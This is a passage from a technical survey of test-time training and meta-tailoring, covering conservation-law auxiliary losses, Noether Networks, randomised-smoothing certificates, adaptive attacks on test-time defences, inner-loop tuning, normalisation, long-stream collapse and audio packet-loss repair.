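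| Meta-tailoring | 10 | 36.0% ± 2.6 |

The method in the first row keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the 20 predicted numbers until they obey the conservation laws. Conserving energy imposes one constraint and conserving momentum in a plane imposes two, so the method can correct errors along only about three of the 20 directions. If the errors were spread evenly across the directions, it would remove roughly 15% of the squared error. It removed 0.7%, so nearly all of the error must have been in directions that don't change energy or momentum.

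Ten steps of tailoring on the same loss did ten times as well. Alet and colleagues suggest that the weights act as a prior on which changes to a prediction are natural. A weight that makes one planet's predicted speed too high probably distorts other parts of the prediction too, so correcting the weight also corrects those parts.

Most of the error reduction in the best result, however, came from training. With no steps at prediction time, the meta-tailored network already had 26.3% less error than the baseline, about three quarters of the 36.0% reduction it reached with ten steps. Those ten steps removed about 13% of the remaining error, compared with 7.5% when they began from ordinary starting weights. Meta-tailoring therefore made adaptation more effective, but it would have been useful even with no computation to spare at prediction time.

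It is unclear why the meta-tailored network was better when frozen. Extra capacity is an unlikely explanation, because the scales and shifts add only about 0.2% to the number of weights and both networks can overfit the training set. Alet and colleagues conjecture that meta-tailoring guides training towards a solution that generalises better. Or any small disturbance of the scales and shifts during training may have the same effect, much as noise often reduces overfitting. Training with random disturbances of equal size would distinguish between the two explanations.

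The experiment included only two runs of each method. The ranges for plain tailoring look narrow because they describe the improvement over the same trained network. The ranges for meta-tailoring compare two separate training runs, which is too few to estimate the spread well. The gap between 7.5% and 26.3% is large enough to hold despite so few runs, but the exact percentages could easily shift with more.

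### A pendulum with friction

The simulated planets conserve energy exactly. Few real systems do, which matters when choosing between an auxiliary loss and a network with the law built in. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, took the second approach. Their network doesn't predict motion directly. It computes a single number H from the position q and momentum p, and derives the motion from its slopes:

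dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

The rate of change of H along the predicted motion is then

(∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

Whatever function the network learns for H, its predictions keep H constant, apart from small numerical integration errors. On frictionless systems, the learned H is very close to the energy. *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics* (2026) found that this works well for an ideal pendulum. Over about 16 swings, the Hamiltonian network's average energy drift was 42 times smaller than a standard network's. Its drift also stayed bounded, while the standard network's kept growing.

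Greydanus and colleagues tested their network on measurements of a real pendulum, which slowly loses energy to friction, and found that the network kept the energy roughly constant. They call this a fundamental limitation, since the design assumes that a conserved quantity exists.

Alet and colleagues used the same measurements. They added scales and shifts to the standard network and meta-tailored it with the change in energy as the auxiliary loss. It predicted the pendulum's long-term motion better than both the standard network and the Hamiltonian one. The inner loop takes only a few steps, so it reduces the energy error without forcing it to zero. The learning rate and number of steps determine how strictly the network conserves energy. Alet and colleagues chose three steps at a rate of 0.1, which gave the lowest long-term error on the training data of the settings they tried. The outer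 loop can also compensate for friction, because it trains the network on the motion predicted after the energy correction.

The evidence comes from one pendulum. The comparison also favoured tailoring in one respect, because Alet and colleagues gave it the formula for the energy, while the Hamiltonian network had to learn its own.

### Learning the conserved quantity

Alet and colleagues acknowledge that the need for a formula is a limitation. A designer can write down a pendulum's energy from its angle and momentum, but would find it hard to write a loss for conservation of mass when the data are video pixels.

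Later the same year, Alet, Doblar and colleagues (2021), in *Noether Networks*, proposed learning the loss. The name refers to Emmy Noether's theorem that every continuous symmetry of a physical system has a matching conserved quantity. For example, the laws of motion are the same today as tomorrow, and the matching quantity is energy. A Noether Network contains a predictor with weights θ and a second function g_φ, with its own weights φ, which computes some quantity from the state of the system. The auxiliary loss measures how much this quantity changes over the predicted sequence x̃_1, …, x̃_T that follows the known state x_0:

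L_aux = Σ |g_φ(x_0) − g_φ(x̃_t)|²

The inner loop takes one step on θ to lower this loss, and the network predicts the sequence again. The outer loop compares the new prediction with the true sequence and updates both θ and φ. Since φ affects the final prediction only through the inner step, training it requires second derivatives.

The outer loop trains g to improve the final prediction, whether or not the quantity g computes stays exactly constant in the data. Training therefore doesn't favor a constant g. Any motion would conserve it perfectly, but its gradient is zero, so the inner step would change nothing and the final prediction would be no better.

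The first test used formulas for g, so the answer can be checked. A program generated every formula up to a certain length that respects physical units, which gave 41,460 for a pendulum and 72,372 for a mass on a spring. It fitted the constants in each formula and kept those whose values varied at least a hundred times less along real motions than along random sequences. This left 210 formulas for the pendulum and 219 for the spring. The program then meta-tailored a network with each remaining formula and chose the one that gave the lowest long-term error on the training data.

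| System | Formula found | True or hand-written formula |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal pendulum | p² − 2.99 cos q | p² − 3.00 cos q |
| Ideal spring | q² + 1.002 p² | q² + 1.000 p² |
| Real pendulum | p² − 2.39 cos q | p² − 2.4 cos q |

On the ideal pendulum, the network's error fell from 0.0563 to 0.0423, compared with 0.0422 using the true formula. On the spring, it fell only slightly, from 0.0174 to 0.0165. On the real pendulum, the learned loss reduced the standard network's error by more than a factor of ten, matched the hand-written loss and beat the Hamiltonian network. This largely answers the worry that tailoring did better only because it was given the formula. However, the search still started from clean variables (angle and momentum) and a short list of suitable operations.

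In the video tests, g was a neural network. One test used films of objects sliding down a ramp and hitting a second object. With only 311 training sequences, the standard video model overfitted and often morphed unfamiliar objects into familiar ones. Conserving a learned set of 64 numbers slightly improved all four measures of picture quality, and helped more in later frames. The learned numbers depended mostly on the region around the sliding object. In another test, on a simulated pendulum with a motor, Alet, Doblar and colleagues also trained the standard model for as many extra rounds as the Noether Network had received. The standard model didn't improve, so extra training alone can't explain the gain there.

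A bound on the generalisation gap for a simple class of models supports the method. Without a conservation law, the bound depends on d, the number of dimensions of the state. Enforcing the law replaces d with m, the dimension of the set of states that share one value of the conserved quantity g. If g is constant, m equals d and the bound doesn't improve. If instead every state has its own value of g, m is zero, and the only prediction that conserves g is that nothing moves. That prediction has no generalisation gap, but it is wrong, and the error shows up in the training loss. A useful quantity lies between these extremes. The bound also assumes that the model conserves g completely, which a single inner step doesn't achieve.

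Learning the loss also gives up part of tailoring's appeal, which is that a known law holds for every query. A learned g comes from the training data, so it may work poorly on queries unlike that data. A hand-written loss is safer when the designer can write down the law. Later work on learning conserved quantities includes *Noether's razor* (2024).

### Photographs from the training source

No conservation law helps classify photographs, so Alet and colleagues used the contrastive loss from SimCLR, a method for training image networks without labels. Researchers usually test SimCLR by freezing the trained network and training a single linear layer on its features with labelled images. Alet and colleagues did not change how the network was trained and meta-tailored only the linear layer. For each labelled image, the program first lowers the contrastive loss on that image and then trains the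 linear layer on the adapted features.

On CIFAR-10, tailoring raised accuracy by 0.5 to 0.8 points at every amount of labelled data tested, from 50 to 5,000 labels per class. This is about as much as doubling the number of labels. The results are averages over five trainings of the linear layer, though all five used the same SimCLR network.

These figures come from moving the image's features directly, without adapting any weights. Alet and colleagues also tried adapting the network's scales and shifts, with similar results. They reported the first version because it was slightly more stable, gave somewhat larger gains and ran much faster. Moving the output directly had barely helped with the planets, but here a layer trained on the adapted features still turns them into an answer.

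Part of the gain may come from using more versions of each image. The inner loop used 16 altered copies of each query, while the baseline was the ordinary frozen classifier. A stronger baseline would have averaged the frozen classifier's predictions over the same copies. This kind of averaging accounted for nearly all of MEMO's gain on CIFAR-10.1.

Alet and colleagues also tested rotation prediction on this SimCLR network, but adapting with it didn't help, because the best inner learning rate was zero. The rotation branch predicted the angle correctly for 80.5% of test images, so poor training doesn't explain the result. Sun and colleagues had gained 0.2 points with the same task on undamaged CIFAR-10 images, so rotation helped little in either case on data from the training source. Sun and colleagues' network had learned classification and rotation prediction together, while Alet and colleagues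 added rotation prediction to features learned in another way. Alet and colleagues also point out that under distribution shift the classifier already receives unfamiliar features, so adaptation can do less harm.

### A radius within which the answer can't change

An attacker can often change an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet a network misclassifies it. *Randomised smoothing* turns any classifier f into one with a guarantee against such changes. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to the image many times, lets f classify each noisy copy, and answers with the most frequent class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change it can withstand. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and f gives the top class with probability at least p_A and every other class with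 probability at most p_B. Then no change smaller than

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is 0.64, and it grows to 1.16 if the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. A change of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 of their 255 levels.

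The proof is easiest with two classes. Among all classifiers that give the top class to a share p_A of the noisy copies, the one most easily fooled by an attacker's change δ has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The change moves the noisy copies ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations towards that boundary, so the top class's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In practice the program estimates the probabilities from about 100,000 noisy copies of each image, so the certificate holds with high probability, not certainty.

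The theorem holds for any f, so f can run its own inner loop on every noisy copy. But the result for each copy must not depend on the others, which means f can't carry adapted weights from one copy to the next.

Alet and colleagues used an auxiliary loss that makes f vary less around the query. The loss compares the features of an image with those of slightly noisier versions, and is low when the features point in the same direction. Alet and colleagues meta-tailored networks with one inner step on this loss and measured the *average certified radius*, the mean of R over the test images, counting misclassified images as zero. The table compares their results with three ways of training a frozen classifier for smoothing: on noisy images alone, on images altered by an attack, and with MACER, which directly optimizes for a larger radius.

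| Images | σ | Frozen, noisy images | Meta-tailored | Frozen, attacked images | Frozen, MACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.470 | 0.494 | 0.528 | 0.544 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.720 | 0.819 | 0.815 | 0.831 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 0.863 | 1.032 | 1.003 | 1.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.416 | 0.452 | 0.538 | 0.556 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.491 | 0.542 | 0.709 | 0.726 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.458 | 0.546 | 0.787 | 0.792 |

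Meta-tailoring improved on the plain smoothed classifier by 5% to 20%. It beat both of the stronger frozen methods only on ImageNet at the highest noise level, and on CIFAR-10 it was far behind them. Alet and colleagues think it could improve those methods too, but they didn't test this.

The measure has since lost credibility. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a classifier that always gives the same answer can have an arbitrarily large average radius, given enough noisy copies of each image. The average also depends heavily on easy images. With σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image adds as much to the average as raising another image's radius from 0 to 0.76.

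The ImageNet results hold up reasonably well against this criticism, because meta-tailoring also certified more images at every radius that could be certified. At σ = 0.5, it correctly classified 66% of images, compared with 57% for the plain smoothed classifier. It certified 54% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 46%, and 31% at a radius of 1.5, compared with 29%. On CIFAR-10 at the same noise level, the advantage disappeared at a radius of 1. Methods that keep the model frozen have also improved since then. In tests by Sun, Mao and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the best existing method reached an average radius of 0.76, compared with 0.56 for training on noisy images alone.

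It is harder to tell how much of the ImageNet gain came from adaptation. Alet and colleagues started from the weights that Cohen and colleagues had trained, meta-tailored them for five more passes through the data, and compared the result with published figures for the original classifier. The comparison doesn't include the original classifier after five more passes of ordinary training, or the meta-tailored network with its inner loop switched off. In the planet experiment, the network without an inner loop achieved three quarters of the gain.

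### Attackers who know about the adaptation

A certificate covers every attack within its radius, even one by someone who knows exactly how the inner loop works. Alet and colleagues also suggested a broader defence, which has no such guarantee. An attacker usually studies a fixed model and looks for a change δ that fools it. With tailoring, the altered image x + δ changes the model's weights to θ_x+δ, so the attacker faces a different model from the one studied.

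But the attacker can run the inner loop too, which weakens this argument. The loop needs no label and follows a known procedure, so anyone with the starting weights can work out how the model will respond to a given δ and choose δ accordingly.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) carried out such attacks on nine defences that run an optimisation or another iterative procedure before answering. Most change the image to remove the attacker's alterations, and two change the model's internal computation. The table shows four that use signals like the auxiliary losses in test-time training, with the percentage of attacked CIFAR-10 images that each classified correctly.

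| What the defence does before answering | Under weaker attacks | Under the attacks of Croce and colleagues | Frozen model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts the activations to reduce a reconstruction error | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Changes the image until altered copies get similar predictions | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Changes the image to lower a contrastive loss | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Changes the image to raise confidence in the current answer | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |

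The defence in the first row is the closest to tailoring with scales and shifts, because it adds an adjustable offset to the activations in each layer and fits the offsets to the query by gradient descent. Its designers had argued that attacking the whole procedure would be infeasible. Croce and colleagues let the defence compute its offsets, held them fixed, and followed the gradient of the classification loss back to the image. This attack ignores how the offsets depend on the image, but it still cut accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and a stronger search cut it to 5.6%. These attacks could change each pixel by at most 2 levels out of 255, compared with 8 in the other rows.

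The last row shows that a defence can look strong without making the model more robust. Raising the model's confidence in its current answer leaves the answer, and therefore the decision boundary, unchanged. But it flattens the loss around the image, so many attacks can't get a useful gradient. An attack that uses only the predicted label doesn't need a gradient, and the defended and frozen models scored the same against it.

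Five of the nine defences started from a frozen model that already resisted attacks. Adaptation made four of these models slightly worse and left the fifth unchanged. The other four defences improved on very weak frozen models, but the best reached only 33.7%, compared with roughly 60% for several frozen models trained to resist attacks. Croce and colleagues still consider the approach promising, partly because the defender's extra computation might force the attacker to do even more.

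They list tailoring among further defences but didn't test it, so its uncertified resistance to attack remains unknown. Based on their recommendations, a fair test would attack the complete procedure, including the inner loop, and try images that fool the frozen model and attacks that need no gradients. It would also report the frozen model's accuracy under attack, since the defence has to beat it.

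## Setting up the inner loop

After choosing an auxiliary loss and starting weights, a designer must still decide which weights to update, how large each update should be, how many updates to make, and which weights the next query should start from. Poor choices can undo the benefit of a good loss.

### Which weights to change

Changing a weight can help only if it affects both the auxiliary loss, which supplies the gradient, and the main prediction. In a Y-shaped network, only the shared layers meet both conditions, and Sun and colleagues adapted all of them. That gives the inner loop a lot of freedom to fit a single image, so the steps have to be small.

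Tent and CNGrad adapt only scales and shifts. This takes little compute and limits how much adaptation can harm the model, but it can change the model too little to help. Wang and colleagues tested Tent on driving videos, where the task is to label every pixel as road, car, person and so on. On the validation videos, a frozen model and Tent both scored 53.8% (the average overlap between predicted and true regions), while adapting the whole encoder by filling in hidden patches reached 55.4%. The two methods use different losses, so the choice of weights may not explain the whole difference. But earlier work had also found that adapting normalisation layers didn't help with ordinary street scenes, although it helped a lot with computer-generated corruption.

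Alet and colleagues point out that adapting only the last layers saves time, because the gradient doesn't have to pass back through the rest of the network. This suits losses computed from the output, such as one that enforces a conservation law. It can't work with a rotation-prediction branch that splits off before those layers, and it can't repair features that noise has corrupted in earlier layers. The method in *In-Place Test-Time Training* spreads the change more widely through a language model by updating the final matrix of its fully connected blocks.

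Large language models have so many weights that designers often use *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA. It leaves a weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 4, B has four columns and A has four rows, so together they contain 32,768 weights, about 0.2% as many. B starts at zero and A at small random values, so the model's output is unchanged until the first step. Discarding B and A resets the model.

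This arrangement also affects the step size. Let G be the gradient with respect to W, and η the learning rate. The gradient with respect to A is BᵀG, which is zero at first, so the first step changes only B, and W changes by −ηGAᵀA. Since A appears twice, doubling its random starting values makes the first step four times as long. A learning rate tuned for one way of initialising LoRA may therefore be badly wrong for another.

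Xu, Chen and Yin (2026), in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs*, use rank 4 and adapt two matrices in each attention layer. *Memory Internalization via Test-Time Training for Long-Video Understanding* (2026), which stores a video's content in a model's weights, uses causal tracing to choose which layers to adapt. Causal tracing intervenes on internal activations to find those that the output depends on.

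A designer can compare two choices of which weights to update by running the inner loop with each on the same labelled examples. If the auxiliary loss barely falls at any stable learning rate, the set of updated weights is too small. If the auxiliary loss falls easily while the main-task loss rises, a smaller set is worth trying before abandoning that auxiliary loss.

### Step size and number of steps

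The earlier example of the drifting body shows why we can't use the auxiliary loss to choose the step size. The true velocity is 2, the model predicts 2.2, and the auxiliary loss is 0.176. The table shows the result of one step at each of four learning rates.

| Learning rate | Weight after one step | Prediction | Auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.096 | 2.19 | 0.163 |
| 0.02 | 1.026 | 2.05 | 0.011 |
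| 0.1 | 0.730 | 1.46 | 0.871 |
| 0.57 | −1.007 | −2.01 | 0.001 |

A step size of 0.001 has almost no effect. At 0.1, the step overshoots, which shows up as a rise in the auxiliary loss. At 0.57, the step jumps past the correct weight and lands near the other weight that conserves energy, which gives the lowest auxiliary loss in the table but the worst prediction.

Taking more steps has much the same effect as taking larger ones, as long as the gradient doesn't change much along the way. In preliminary tests, Sun and colleagues replaced their ten steps at a learning rate of 0.001 with one step at 0.01, and the results were almost as good.

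A learning rate that suits one model can ruin another. Xu and colleagues adapted language models to each prompt by lowering the loss on the prompt's own tokens, using a fixed learning rate, and measured the average loss per token of the correct answer. For Qwen3-32B, five steps reduced this answer loss only from 2.18 to 2.17. For Llama 3.3 70B, one step reduced it from 2.21 to 2.19, but a second raised it to 5.85 and a fourth to 11.6. At that point, the probability of the right token at a typical position in the answer had fallen from about 11% to 1 in 100,000.

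Labelled examples that the model hasn't trained on are the best guide to both settings:

1. Use examples from a source left out of training, as when measuring alignment.
2. Try several learning rates, each about three times the last. The final rate from ordinary training is a good place to start, although LoRA may need a much higher one.
3. At each rate, run more steps than seem necessary and record both losses after every step. A single run then gives the result for every smaller number of steps.
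4. Pick the combination with the lowest main-task loss. Among near-ties, prefer the one that moves the weights least.
5. Fix the settings before looking at the test data.

If both losses stay flat, the steps are too small or too few. If the auxiliary loss fluctuates or rises, the steps are too large. If the auxiliary loss keeps falling after the main-task loss starts to rise, the inner loop should have stopped when that rise began.

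Wang and colleagues followed the last rule strictly. They chose every setting on nine driving videos, then applied the settings unchanged, in a single run, to videos of everyday scenes. Changing one setting would have improved the results on the new videos, but they kept the original value and reported the lower score.

### A learned step size for each layer

Xu and colleagues replaced the fixed learning rate with a small network that sets the step size for each layer and each step. It receives the average of the language model's first-layer and last-layer features over the prompt, the number k of the current step, and the planned number of steps. For each adapted matrix it outputs a multiplier s, which is never negative. The LoRA weights φ in layer ℓ then change as follows:

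φ_ℓ ← φ_ℓ − η s_ℓ,k ∇L_aux

The outer loop trains only the small network. For each prompt, the outer loop runs the inner loop, measures the loss on the correct answer, and adjusts the multipliers to reduce that loss. To avoid second derivatives, it treats the prompt's gradients as constants. For each pairing of a model and a dataset, training used about 30,000 examples with answers. The method doesn't need answers at test time.

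For comparison, Xu and colleagues trained a version with one multiplier per step, shared by all layers. This version can reproduce any ordinary schedule that lowers the learning rate over time. The table gives the loss per answer token on a mixture of specialist questions, instructions and reasoning problems.

| Model | Frozen | One multiplier per step, after 1 / 5 steps | One per layer and step, after 1 / 5 steps |
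|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.21 | 2.17 / 2.27 | 1.66 / 1.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.18 | 2.13 / 2.09 | 2.11 / 1.89 |

Most of the improvement came from giving each layer its own multiplier. The learned multipliers were largest at the first step and fell quickly afterwards. They showed no simple trend with depth, and neighbouring layers' multipliers could differ by orders of magnitude, so anyone tuning them by hand would be unlikely to find them. Averaging them over prompts lost some of the benefit, so the best step size also depends on the prompt's content.

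The gain in the table is hard to interpret because the small network learned from 30,000 answers and the fixed-rate baseline learned from none. A fairer baseline would be a model fine-tuned on the same answers and then frozen, which Xu and colleagues didn't test. Some of the improvement may come from learning what answers in each dataset look like. The effect on generated text was also uneven. For a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, a score for overlap with the reference answer rose from 0.77 to 0.83 on questions about a supplied passage. For a Llama model with 3 billion weights, it fell from 0.28 to 0.25 on questions with no passage, where the prompt contains little information about the answer.

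### Why batch normalisation breaks

Many image networks contain *batch normalisation* layers. For each feature, the layer subtracts the average over the current batch and divides by the standard deviation. In ordinary training, a batch contains many different images, so these two numbers are fairly stable.

When a batch contains only altered copies of one photograph, normalizing over the batch removes the signal they share. Suppose a feature measures grassiness and has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training images. A picture of a lawn scores about 5, which would normally become (5 − 2)/1 = 3, a strong signal. If all the copies score between 4.9 and 5.1, the layer subtracts about 5 and the signal disappears. It then divides by roughly 0.1, which makes trivial differences between the copies ten times as large.

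Batch normalisation removes whatever the images in a batch have in common. In a batch of different foggy photographs, that includes some of the fog, so normalisation can help. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) recalculated the averages used for normalisation on each batch of 64 different images and made no other change to the network. Accuracy on corrupted photographs rose from 17.3% to 27.9%.

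For single images, the simplest remedy is *group normalisation*, which computes its averages over groups of features within one image, so it doesn't depend on the batch. Sun and colleagues used it for their main results. It also made their frozen network more resistant to almost every type of corruption, but the network took twice as long to train and had slightly higher error on undamaged images.

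For models that already have batch normalisation, Sun and colleagues tried two other options. They first kept those layers fixed during adaptation, but this reduced the gains because it left fewer shared weights to adapt. Updating only on images with a high rotation loss worked better, since a large improvement can outweigh the harm from bad averages. This raised accuracy by 34 points on low-contrast images and by 18 on one kind of blur. It didn't fix the online version, where errors build up over thousands of steps.

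### One query or many

Whether to pool queries also depends on what they have in common. If 1,000 photographs share a corruption, each gives a noisy estimate of the same correction. Averaging their gradients keeps the correction and reduces the noise by a factor of about 32. But if a model predicts too much energy for one set of planets and too little for another, the two corrections move a weight in opposite directions, so averaging can cancel them. That may be why the model did better on the 6,400 planetary queries with separate weights than with shared ones.

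Video lies between the two, because neighbouring frames are alike but distant ones may not be. Wang and colleagues tested two ways of using earlier frames. One carries over the adapted weights, and the other computes the auxiliary loss on a window of the latest 16 frames (1.6 seconds). The first column of results gives scores for outlining objects in three five-minute videos filmed on foot, and the second gives scores for labelling pixels in the test videos of driving. Higher scores are better in both.

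| Method | Everyday videos | Driving videos |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 16.7 | 52.5 |
| Reset for each frame | 35.4 | 52.5 |
| Reset for each frame, 16-frame window | 35.7 | 52.5 |
| Carry weights over | 36.1 | 54.4 |
| Carry weights over, 16-frame window | 37.6 | 54.3 |
| One set of adapted weights for the whole video | 33.6 | 51.2 |

Adapting to the current frame alone gave most of the gain on the everyday videos but none on the driving videos, where all of the improvement came from carrying weights over. The window helped only on the everyday videos.

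Training on the whole video did worse than carrying weights over from frame to frame, even though it used future frames and Wang and colleagues picked its best stopping point using the true answers. When someone walks from the street into a lecture hall, the street frames stop being useful. Frame order also mattered, as Wang and colleagues' method did worse than the frozen model when they shuffled the driving videos.

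They also derived a bound on how far the main-task loss can end up, on average, above the best value nearby. Let k be the number of frames in the window and d the most that one frame can differ from the next. Let σ² be the variance of the difference between the auxiliary and main-task gradients. The bound is

(1/2α) (k²β²d² + σ²/k)

where α measures how sharply the main-task loss curves around its minimum, and β how strongly its gradient depends on the image. The first term grows with k because older frames are less relevant. The second shrinks because averaging removes noise. Their sum is smallest at

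k = (σ² / 2β²d²)^(1/3)

If the scene changes twice as fast, the best window is about 1.6 times shorter. The bound assumes that the two gradients agree on average, so it doesn't distinguish good auxiliary losses from bad ones. The best window also depends on how fast the right adjustment changes, but the bound measures change by comparing images. In a shuffled stream of foggy photographs, successive images have little in common, so the formula gives a short window, even though pooling works very well there.

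### Drift and collapse over long streams

When updated weights are kept from one query to the next, mistakes can carry over too. The danger is greatest with losses that reward confidence, because a model that puts every image in the same class with complete certainty has zero entropy. Press and colleagues say a model has *collapsed* when its accuracy falls below that of the frozen model.

The usual long test joined the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions into a stream of 750,000 images. Press and colleagues built streams of 7.5 million images, in which each corruption gradually fades into another while the overall difficulty stays constant. The table gives average accuracy (%) on the older test and on the new streams of medium difficulty. ETA is a version of Tent that skips images that the model is unsure about or that resemble earlier ones. EATA adds to ETA a penalty for moving far from the starting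 weights. RDumb is ETA reset to its starting weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images.

| Method | 750,000 images | 7.5 million images |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 1.4 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 35.4 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 38.9 |

ETA looked like one of the best methods on the older test but did worse than almost any other on the longer streams. Six of the eight earlier methods that Press and colleagues tested scored below the frozen model on the new streams of medium difficulty. One exception recalculates the batch averages without training any weights, so it has no mistakes to carry over. The other, EATA, fell below the frozen model when they switched to a vision transformer, scoring 38.5% against 42.0%. RDumb scored 50.2% with the same network.

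Resetting works because the model adapts quickly and then loses accuracy slowly. On held-out corruptions, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then fell more gradually than it had risen. The reset interval therefore doesn't have to be exact. Press and colleagues chose it using four corruptions that they kept out of the main test. On these, accuracy was between 46.0% and 46.7% for every interval from 500 to 2,000 steps, but only 42.1% when they reset every 125 steps.

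*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) objects that accuracy drops sharply just after each reset and that the best interval may differ between streams. The drop matters whenever a few hundred bad predictions in a row would be a serious problem. One way to avoid it is to adapt a fresh copy of the model alongside the old one and switch once the new copy has caught up, which requires running both for a while.

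A reset can also depend on a warning sign. In 2022, Volpi and others proposed resetting when the adapted model predicts a very different number of classes from the starting model. In the driving test of Wang and colleagues, this rule raised Tent's score from 52.2% to 52.5%, matching the frozen model, but it lowered the score of a method that trains on its own predictions from 54.0% to 53.6%. Weight size is a poor warning sign because, although Press and colleagues found that weights grew under entropy minimisation, the growth became obvious only after accuracy had collapsed.

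Fewer updates give errors fewer chances to build up. *Remembering by Reconstructing* (2026) uses a method that updates only on every nth video frame, and suggests that future methods could adapt only after conditions change and stop once the adaptation has converged.

### Repairing lost audio

Internet calls send sound in short packets. Some never arrive, and a model at the receiving end fills the gaps. Dissen and Keshet (2026), in *Self-Supervised Test-Time Tuning for Packet Loss Concealment*, adapt such models to each recording with a method called TTT-PLC. It hides some of the packets that did arrive and trains the model to reconstruct them, using the same loss function as in its original training. As in Shocher's super-resolution method, the model trains on its main task, with examples and answers taken from the query.

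These answers also make it possible to choose the number of steps for each recording. In the tests with a music model called PARCnet, the program trains on 90% of the received packets and measures its error on the other 10% at regular intervals. It then uses the weights that gave the lowest error. Dissen and Keshet compared this choice with the best one possible with access to the lost audio. Over 141 combinations of recording and loss rate, the two differed by only 0.02 decibels on average, and by 0.41 at most.

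Test recordings contain the "lost" audio, so a method like this could easily use it by accident. To rule that out, Dissen and Keshet replaced the lost audio with loud noise, ran the adaptation again, and got bit-for-bit identical weights.

Adaptation helped most when the recording was unlike the training data. On speech with 10% of packets missing, the frozen music model's errors had about as much energy as the missing sound. One pass of adaptation reduced the error energy to about 65% of the missing sound's, and the best of five passes reduced it to 57%. On piano music, which the model already handled well, the figure fell only from 30% to 28% and then to 25%. On the speech recordings, the extra passes further improved one automatic rating of perceived sound quality, but another lost part of its gain from the first pass.

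During a live call, the program can't revise sound it has already played. Dissen and Keshet therefore adapt FRN, a speech model that fills in lost packets, one block at a time (30 seconds for the longer recordings). The model repairs a block with its current weights and the program plays it. The model then trains on that block six times and uses the new weights for the next one. Real losses often come in bursts, during which the model has to build on its own guesses, so the training hides short runs of packets instead of single ones. The learning rate is tiny (0.000005), and the model generates the played sound using a running average of its recent weights. The weights carry over from block to block within a recording, then reset before the next recording.

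On 40 recordings of about eight minutes each, a standard speech-quality score rose from 2.442 to 2.482, and 38 of the recordings improved. Adapting to the whole recording in advance gave 2.489, so the streaming version achieved 84% of that gain. Most of the improvement came within about a minute, with no visible drift afterwards. But eight minutes is short compared with the streams on which ETA collapsed. The current code is also too slow for a real call, because training takes several times as long as the audio.

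### Default settings and warning signs

The defaults below are starting points for tuning on held-out labelled data.

| Choice | Default | Warning sign | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, small network | all the layers shared by both tasks | auxiliary loss falls, main-task loss rises | scales and shifts only |
| Weights, large language model | LoRA with a rank of about 4 | auxiliary loss barely falls | a higher learning rate, then more layers or a higher rank |
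| Learning rate | the last rate of ordinary training; higher for LoRA | auxiliary loss rises or jumps about | a rate three to ten times lower |
| Number of steps | 1 to 10 for a single query, 1 per query in a stream | main-task loss turns upwards on held-out data | stop at the turning point |
| Normalisation | group normalisation | results depend on what else is in the batch | update only on inputs with a high auxiliary loss |
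| Queries with a shared corruption | pool them and carry weights over | gains vanish when the inputs arrive in their real order | a shorter window or separate adaptation |
| A property of each query | adapt separately and reset every time | a larger pool gives worse predictions | a pool of one |
| Video or audio | carry weights over within a recording, reset between recordings | accuracy falls after a change of scene | a window of the last few seconds |
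| Long streams | reset about every 1,000 steps | accuracy below the frozen model, or predictions crowding into a few classes | reset at once, then more often |

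## What adaptation costs at prediction time

The computation each query takes depends on the auxiliary loss, the number of steps and which weights the method updates. Some combinations take a fifth more computation than a frozen model, and others take hundreds of times as much.

### Counting forward and backward passes

A frozen image classifier answers a query with one *forward pass*, in which the image goes through the layers in order. A step of the inner loop needs a forward pass to compute the auxiliary loss and a *backward pass*, which goes through the layers in reverse to compute the gradient. After the last step, the query goes through the adapted model to produce the answer. Alet and colleagues assume that a backward pass takes as long as a forward pass. With s steps there are s + 1 forward passes and s backward passes, so the cost relative to the frozen model is

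2s + 1

Five steps therefore cost 11 times as much as no adaptation.

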